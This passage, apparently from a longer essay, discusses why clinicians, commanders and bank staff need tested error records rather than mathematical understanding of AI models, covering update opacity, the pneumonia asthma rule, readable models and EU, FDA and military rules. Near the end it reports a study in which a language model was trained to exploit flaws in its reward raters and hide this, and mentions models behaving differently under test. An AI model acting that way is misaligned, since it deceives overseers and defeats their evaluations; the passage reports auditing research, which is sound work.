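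D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a model that warns of sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients. Hospitals usually do the relevant blood test in the morning, and repeat it at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the patient's risk, but it depends on the hospital's routine, which can change. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. All the versions relied on such clues, but to different degrees. Two versions with different starting weights mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

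The evidence is weaker for a third model, which classified skin conditions. Its ten versions seemed to differ by more than chance on only one skin type.

If a clinic's supplier retrains a network from scratch, the new model may behave differently with the clinic's camera, even if the supplier changed nothing on purpose. Months of experience with the old model, or a published study of it, would then be a poor guide to the new one. The usual held-back test can miss this problem, but a further test on photographs from the camera the clinic will use can detect it. Whoever plans the tests therefore has to know one fact about the mathematics of training, that repeating the same training can produce a different learned function, while a nurse who takes the photographs needs only a list of approved cameras.

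### Updates that make experience misleading

Developers also retrain programs, often to keep up with changes in the patient population. A user's experience with the old version can then be misleading, even if the new version is better.

Suppose the old version of a program reads 900 of 1,000 films correctly and the new version reads 930. The new version corrects 90 of the old one's 100 mistakes but misreads 60 films that the old one read correctly. Suppose also that a doctor has learned exactly which kinds of film the old version misreads, so she reads those 100 herself and gets 90 right.

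| | Mistakes where she follows the program | Mistakes where she reads the film herself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New version, old habits | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The program now makes fewer mistakes, but patients receive seven times as many wrong readings. The loss would be smaller in practice, because no real doctor knows a program's weaknesses this exactly. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did much worse after an update, and recovered only as they learned how the new version behaved.

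Hatherley calls the underlying problem update opacity, meaning that even experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why the current version gives a different output for the same case than an earlier version did. Heatmaps and similar explanations do not help, because they describe only the current version. Hospitals may also update their copies separately, using data from their own patients, so a doctor who works in two hospitals could use two different models with the same name.

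An overall accuracy score does not show the 60 new mistakes. Developers can measure them with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 840/900, or 93 per cent. Developers can aim for a higher score when they retrain, but this usually makes the improvement smaller. To calculate the score, they also need to know the right answers, which is difficult for a condition such as sepsis.

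The score measures how many new mistakes the program makes but not where it makes them. Hatherley considers giving users an "update card" after each change, with the new error rates and weak points. He doubts such general information would help much with a particular case, and nobody could keep this up for a program that changes every other day. A card naming the kinds of film on which the two versions differ would seem more useful, at least if updates were rare. With updates, unlike the earlier failures, the user herself has to know that the program has changed and where its errors now lie. She can't correct her habits without that knowledge, and a department manager can't correct habits he doesn't know she has.

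### The asthma rule

A better test or a better error record would have been enough in the failures described so far. The best argument for reading the learned function comes from a case where more of the usual testing would have made a dangerous model look safer.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

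Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might send patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

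The patients in the test set came from the same hospitals as those in the training set and had received the same care, so a model gained accuracy by predicting that asthmatics would survive. Checking the results for asthmatics separately would have made the mistake look correct, although the same kind of check would have exposed the problem with intensive care films. The target was again a proxy, because the records showed who died after treatment, while the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it. To test that directly, researchers would have had to send asthmatics home and count the deaths. Doctors using the program would also have learned of the error from the deaths of asthmatics they had sent home.

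The team was fairly sure the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew ways to remove it. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the old project. It adds up separate contributions:

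score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs of facts

The model had 46 curves, one for each recorded fact, that a doctor can look at on a graph. It also had ten terms for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients, and Caruana says it matched the best of the old neural networks.

The graphs showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowered the predicted risk, as asthma did, presumably because these patients also get faster care. Nobody on the project had known this in the 1990s, although by then they understood what was wrong with the asthma rule. In principle, a doctor who knew the prediction target and the data could have listed every group of patients who get faster care. The project had such doctors, and they had asthma as an example, but they did not find the other patterns until they could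 read them off a model.

Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors would have to judge how much it should rise, because the records can't show that. The repair would also tend to lower the model's score on the old test set, since, as Caruana (2022) notes, models that use these patterns score better on it. A hospital that bought whichever model had the highest AUC could therefore end up with the dangerous one. Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data before training, because the model may then learn the same pattern from something that accompanies asthma, such as wheezing.

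The researchers and a few doctors found and corrected these problems before any patient was involved. The doctor who later sees a patient with pneumonia would not have to look at the graphs.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. She points out that an attached explanation can't match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

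Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data. The larger gains came from reading a model, noticing a fault in the data, correcting it and training again.

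Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model trained on records from Florida, which fits into one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two were about equally accurate. The longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks enter 1 per cent of the answers wrongly, the share of forms with at least one error is

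1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task. She accepts that a rule applied too widely could drive companies away from work where machine learning would be useful.

The usual reply, which Hatherley attributes to London, is that patients will suffer if doctors have to use less accurate programs. The pneumonia researchers did lose a good deal of measured accuracy when they chose logistic regression. But some of that accuracy may have come from patterns that would have harmed patients, like the asthma rule, and later readable models closed the gap. Hatherley adds that only experiments can show whether doctors do better with a readable program that is slightly less accurate. For now, he thinks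 readable models will often be the best choice.

Rudin admits that readability is much harder to define for images. No single brightness value in an X-ray has a meaning of its own, so there is no equivalent of the graph for asthma. She still thinks developers can build some forms of readability into an image network without losing accuracy. She also writes that a readable model, or even an opaque one with an explanation, would have exposed the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. That seems too hopeful, because although heatmaps drew attention to the metal markers, they could hardly have isolated a clue that was present in most of the image.

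A readable model also helps only if someone studies it carefully. People who could see the apartment formula were no better at correcting its mistakes than people who could not, whereas the doctors who saw the asthma rule were at a project meeting and had time to think about it. Sometimes experts don't need to see the whole function. Rudin complains that judges may not realise that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, but either a readable model or a list of the inputs would show them this.

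Her milder proposal seems well justified for models that work from a table of named facts. It would cost sellers little, and the pneumonia project shows what a readable model can reveal. For X-rays and text, buyers do not yet have a comparable alternative to the large networks.

### Models without a fixed use

Large language models raise a further difficulty because people use them for almost anything. Testers can't calculate an error rate in use without a list of the types of case and the share of each, and nobody has either for a general-purpose model. Suppose a tester considered only medicine, and distinguished 200 kinds of request, 20 languages and five levels of user knowledge. That makes 20,000 combinations. By the 3/n bound, the tester would need 3,000 faultless answers for each combination to show an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent, or 60 million answers in total. Someone who knows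 the subject would have to check every answer, and the tester would have to repeat the whole process for the next version of the model.

Testers therefore try a small selection of inputs and assume that the model will do about as well on the rest. D'Amour and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they compared 100 versions of an early language model. All 100 scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores varied far more on tests designed to expose shortcuts, and a version that did well on one of these tests often did no better than the others on the next. Current models are much larger and more capable, so these figures are out of date, but a good result on one kind of task is still only indirect evidence about another. MITRE also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that, as AI systems multiply and interact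 with people, they will need more tests than anyone can carry out.

All such tests are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in real use as it does during a test, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

Practice has a similar limit. A doctor who has used a language model for a year to write letters to patients knows a lot about how it does that task. She may assume it is equally good at checking drug doses, because a colleague who explained illnesses so well would probably know the doses too. Her experience with letters is no evidence of that. It would help her to know that developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text, so a fluent answer may be wrong.

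A hospital can make the problem manageable by approving a language model for one task, such as summarising discharge notes, with fixed instructions and a known range of patients. Its staff can then sort the cases into types, count the errors and keep a record, as they would for an X-ray program. That record does not apply when a doctor asks the same model about a dose, which she might do without anyone else knowing.

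## Who has to understand what: developers, evaluators and users

When a doctor consults her hospital's record of a language model's errors, she accepts the figures because she trusts the colleagues who sorted the cases and counted the mistakes. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that experts get much of their knowledge this way. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Some had built equipment and others had analysed part of the data, and none of them could have done the whole experiment alone. Some could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either each physicist knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

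A radiologist who relies on other people's tests of a program is in much the same position as a physicist who relies on a colleague's measurements. Hardwig wrote that the people one relies on must be truthful, competent, conscientious and good judges of how much they know. A radiologist can't directly check whether a software company's staff have these qualities, so she has to look for outward signs of them.

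### Reasons to trust a tester

Evaluators of a medical program need skill in both statistics and medicine. Their independence also matters, because people who profit from a good result tend to make choices that favour it, often without lying. Epic scored its sepsis model against billing codes and got a better result than a University of Michigan team, which was not selling a model and used a clinical definition of sepsis.

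Disclosure has to include the tests that went badly. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. Its chance of getting through 60 films of collapsed lungs without a miss is only about 5 per cent, so a clean result looks impressive. But if the company quietly runs ten such tests on different films, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

1 − (1 − 0.95⁶⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

The company could publish only that one test without saying anything false. A hospital can protect itself by asking for a list of all the tests, which doesn't require knowing the program's equations.

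Holding a company accountable for a faulty program gives it a reason to test properly, even if no customer could understand the tests. If the company has to recall the program or pay for the harm, it may lose more from a misleadingly favorable test than it gains.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar division of labour for people subject to models' decisions, such as job applicants. Experts produce the grounds for trusting a model by documenting, validating, auditing and monitoring it. The public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done this properly. A radiologist is between the two groups. She receives assurance about the program, but she also knows things about her patients that the testers don't, and her patients rely on her.

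### When the developers do not know either

Someone understood each part of the physics experiment that Hardwig discusses, so a patient person could have collected the whole argument for its result from the 99 authors. Nobody can do this with a large network, because no one at the company that built it knows the learned function. Other people can't gain that knowledge by trusting the company, because trust only passes on knowledge that someone already has.

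A hospital has good reason to believe developers about their data, training target and test results. But when developers explain why the network reads a certain kind of film correctly, they are usually offering a hypothesis, and the hospital should ask how they tested it.

Outside testers are more valuable when developers don't fully understand what they have built. The developers of a large network have less of an advantage over outsiders than the maker of an ordinary machine, who knows how he designed it to work. A hospital with 5,000 well-labelled scans of its own may know more than the developers of an image-reading program about how it performs on the hospital's patients.

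This kind of trust also has to be renewed more often, because somebody has to test the network again whenever its surroundings change. That makes Hardwig's requirement that people judge well how much they know especially important. A developer meets it by stating which patients, scanners and settings nobody has tested the network with.

### Running a model and looking inside it

An outside evaluator who can only run a program can still learn a lot about it. She can measure its error rate for each type of patient, change one thing in a medical image to see whether the program's score changes, and compare two versions on the same cases. She needs the correct answers for the test cases, but she doesn't need access to the model's weights.

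Access to the weights makes some searches much faster. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which parts of a film the score is most sensitive to, and the film has 1,000 by 1,000 brightness values. If she can only run the program, she has to change each value separately, which takes a million runs. With the weights, she can calculate the slope of the score with respect to all million values at once, in about the time of a few runs. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find slopes with respect to the weights. The slopes she calculates describe only the effects of small changes to this one film, so she would use them to choose what to test next, not as proof of what the network has learned.

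An evaluator can also learn from material outside the program, such as the developer's test results and the list of training data. For Zech and colleagues' networks, this material would have contained hints of the shortcut.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a contest that shows what access to a model's weights and training data can add. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that rate answers during training, and not to admit this. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the data and examining activity inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and it failed. Because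 it lacked both the weights and the data, the contest doesn't show which it needed more, and four teams is a very small sample.

Access to a model's internals is most useful when the model might behave differently in a test than in use, because more tests of the same kind can't settle that doubt. Using that access requires people who know the mathematics well. A hospital doesn't need to employ such people if it can rely on evaluators who do.

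### What the rules ask of users

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and for deployers, who use them at work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which medical software is exempt from regulation as a device. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, covers banks.

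| Rule | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Employers "support the development of AI literacy" of staff | Binding in this form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a system can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | As Article 13 |
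| FDA guidance | Clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation | A condition of exemption |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders understand "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" | Binding within the department |
| Bank guidance | Users have "a clear understanding of a model's limitations" | Not enforceable |

None of these provisions requires users to understand mathematics. The earlier version of Article 4 came closest to setting a standard of knowledge, since it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Under the new version, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union says it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Employers must consider their staff's technical knowledge when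 planning training, but the article does not specify how much anyone should have.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments did not change their wording. Article 13 requires instructions that state, among other things, how accurate a system is, what could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing the system be able to stay aware of the danger of overreliance and to disregard or override an output. Together, these requirements are close to a legal description of operational understanding.

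The amendments postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's own list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products such as medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which regulated products can follow their own sector's rules instead of parts of the act, provided those rules protect people equally well. A program already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so an X-ray program with frozen weights could stay exempt from both articles for years.

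### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law does not generally require software to let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations. However, a statute exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must allow this review so that professionals do not have to rely primarily on its recommendations. The FDA regulates decision support software as a device if it does not meet the statute's criteria, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

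Programs that analyse medical images are devices, so qXR-Detect has to go through the FDA even if a radiologist can review the basis for its marks. According to DocNotes (2026), a medical blog, a developer who seeks the exemption for other software must explain in plain language, among other things, the inputs, the data sources behind the logic and how the developer built the model. An article in the National Law Review adds that the clinician should receive relevant facts about the patient and be told what remains unknown. Another article in the same publication reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Urgency matters because a nurse with two minutes to act on an alarm has little time to review the basis for it.

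These conditions suit a program that matches a patient's results to a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline and see whether it applies. They suit a large network less well, because a doctor may know all its inputs and how the developers trained it and still not know why it recommends a particular drug for this patient.

### Weapons and banks

Directive 3000.09 requires training that teaches operators and commanders how a weapon's autonomy functions and what its limits are under realistic conditions. It calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not require them to follow the algorithm, although "functioning" could mean the mechanism. It also repeats the department's principle that "relevant personnel" should have an "appropriate understanding" of AI technology and how it was developed, but does not specify how much of this an operator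 needs. The directive covers weapons, not planning software, although commanders increasingly use both.

Bank regulators are more explicit about who needs technical knowledge. Their April 2026 guidance, which replaced the 2011 text known as SR 11-7, calls for "effective challenge", meaning that experts examine a model critically throughout its life. These experts need the skill to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Users should know the model's limitations, watch how it performs and draw on other information as well.

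Even experts don't always have to study a model's theory. The Federal Reserve says that for some models it may be more practical to compare them with others or use measures of interpretability. If a supplier keeps its code secret, a bank should still learn about the model's design, data and performance, and check its results against what actually happened.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. For now, the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. These are the models whose range of uses is hardest to test. The agencies plan to ask for information about them, according to the consultancy KPMG.

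### Specialists near the user

Banks employ model validators so that loan officers don't have to validate models themselves. Nuclear plants similarly put an engineer on each shift. In their War on the Rocks essay, Eichler and Thompson propose "application translators" for military units, officers or sergeants who know computer science and statistics well. They would not build the software, but they would know it thoroughly, fix problems, teach their colleagues and report to the developers. Eichler and Thompson compare them to the maintenance crews whom pilots can ask about an aircraft. They point out that soldiers have no one comparable to ask about software, because contractors build and maintain most of it.

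A soldier whose drone reports a 59 per cent chance of hostile men a kilometre away has no time to ask a technical specialist what the score means. The specialist has to help before the patrol, for example by checking how often earlier scores near 59 per cent were right in this region. That requires records of what the drone reported and who the people turned out to be. If the contractor withholds the records, or nobody finds out who the people were, the specialist's training in computer science will be of little help.

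A hospital's validation team can do the same job under better conditions, because hospitals often learn what was wrong with a patient. The team can run a new program for some weeks without showing anyone the results, compare its output with the final diagnoses, and sort the errors by scanner and type of patient. It then chooses an alarm threshold, tells the staff where the program is weak, and repeats the test after every update. The choice of threshold alone can justify the effort, because Michigan and Emory needed such different settings for the same sepsis model.

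Many hospitals don't do this. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Among those that did, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had checked it for bias. A small hospital may not be able to afford a statistician, though several could share one. As in banking, the statistician also needs standing, because finding that an alarm is useless doesn't protect patients if nobody will switch it off.

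Balis and O'Neill (2022) also emphasise organisation in *Trust in AI: Rethinking Future Command*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They argue that commanders have to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, but that trust in the surrounding organisation is the hardest to achieve and arguably the most important. They want commanders to understand enough about AI to challenge it as well as work with it, but they don't say how much that is.

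### Trusting a plan

Tests and a local error record are most useful when somebody can eventually find out whether the output was right. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that commanders can't judge plans and forecasts of enemy intent this way. Soldiers can in principle check whether a program has identified a tank correctly. But an attack it recommends may fail even though it was the best option available, or succeed even though the reasoning behind it was bad.

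Pfaff therefore wants commanders to judge "fit", meaning how well the whole arrangement of people, programs and data suits the situation. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system presents the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly, without requiring too much effort from the staff. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together arrive at plausible explanations that suit the circumstances. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next ones. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly, to notice when the staff's understanding begins to diverge from what is happening on the battlefield.

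Pfaff's longer study, *Fighting with Data* (2026), gives the example of a program that flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They have the program look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and they revise their view as reports come in. They need to know what the program can detect and what the enemy might be doing, but not how the program adjusts its weights.

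Pfaff is right to distinguish identifying a tank from recommending a plan, but he draws the distinction too sharply for forecasts. If a program has given an enemy unit a 70 per cent chance of moving within a day on 200 occasions, the staff can check whether about 140 of those forecasts were followed by a move. Such a record goes out of date as the enemy adapts, but it is still evidence. Plans are harder to check, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have achieved. Pfaff also reports no trial in which his proposed measures led to better decisions. A staff could find an explanation coherent and plausible and still be wrong, so measures of fit can't replace checks against events where those are possible.

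Pfaff also discusses the argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Greater reliability can make outcomes worse in this way, but only up to a point. Suppose a program errs in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch eight errors in ten, so 2 per cent of cases go wrong. A better program errs in 3 per cent of cases, but its less attentive users catch only one error in ten, so 2.7 per cent go wrong. If the error rate fell to 1 per cent, fewer cases would go wrong than with the first program, even if nobody checked anything. Somebody near the user should therefore measure how many errors users miss as well as how many the program makes.

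Using AI to cut staff may speed up work, but it leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. Pfaff cites a report that an American army corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken many more during the Iraq War.

### Who answers for a mistake

Critics can object that dividing up knowledge also divides responsibility. Suppose a program misses a collapsed lung after an update. The radiologist says the hospital had approved the program, the hospital's team says it tested the previous version, and the company says it mentioned the change in its release notes. All three may be telling the truth, which would leave the patient with nobody to hold to account.

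Warnings can also get lost between people. If a developer discovers a fault, the news may have to pass from the engineers to the company's customer service, then to the hospital's team, the head of department and the radiologist. That is four handovers. If each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the warning arrives with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

so a third of warnings never reach the person reading the films.

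Teaching the radiologist mathematics would not fix this, because she still would not know that the program had changed or what the engineers had found. A better remedy is to hold people responsible for the decisions they make and give them a right to the information those decisions require. The person who approves an update would be responsible for testing it, the company for reporting faults directly to the radiologist, and the radiologist for what she could see in the film and for reporting errors she noticed.

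Under the amended AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk program can legally become its provider and take over the maker's duties. The original maker must then hand over technical documentation, tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it access for testing. A maker that fails to do so can be fined. But the Act exempts makers who have clearly said that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a general language model against the maker's terms could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information.

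People who are responsible for how a model is used also need the authority to act. Article 26 of the act requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital makes a radiologist responsible for every film but gives her 20 seconds for each and no way to switch the program off, the arrangement protects the hospital more than the patient. For the same reason, Huang and Grote are right that developers and the institutions using a model should have to show that it is reliable. Those organizations have the test results and can order more tests, while the radiologist sees one film at a time.
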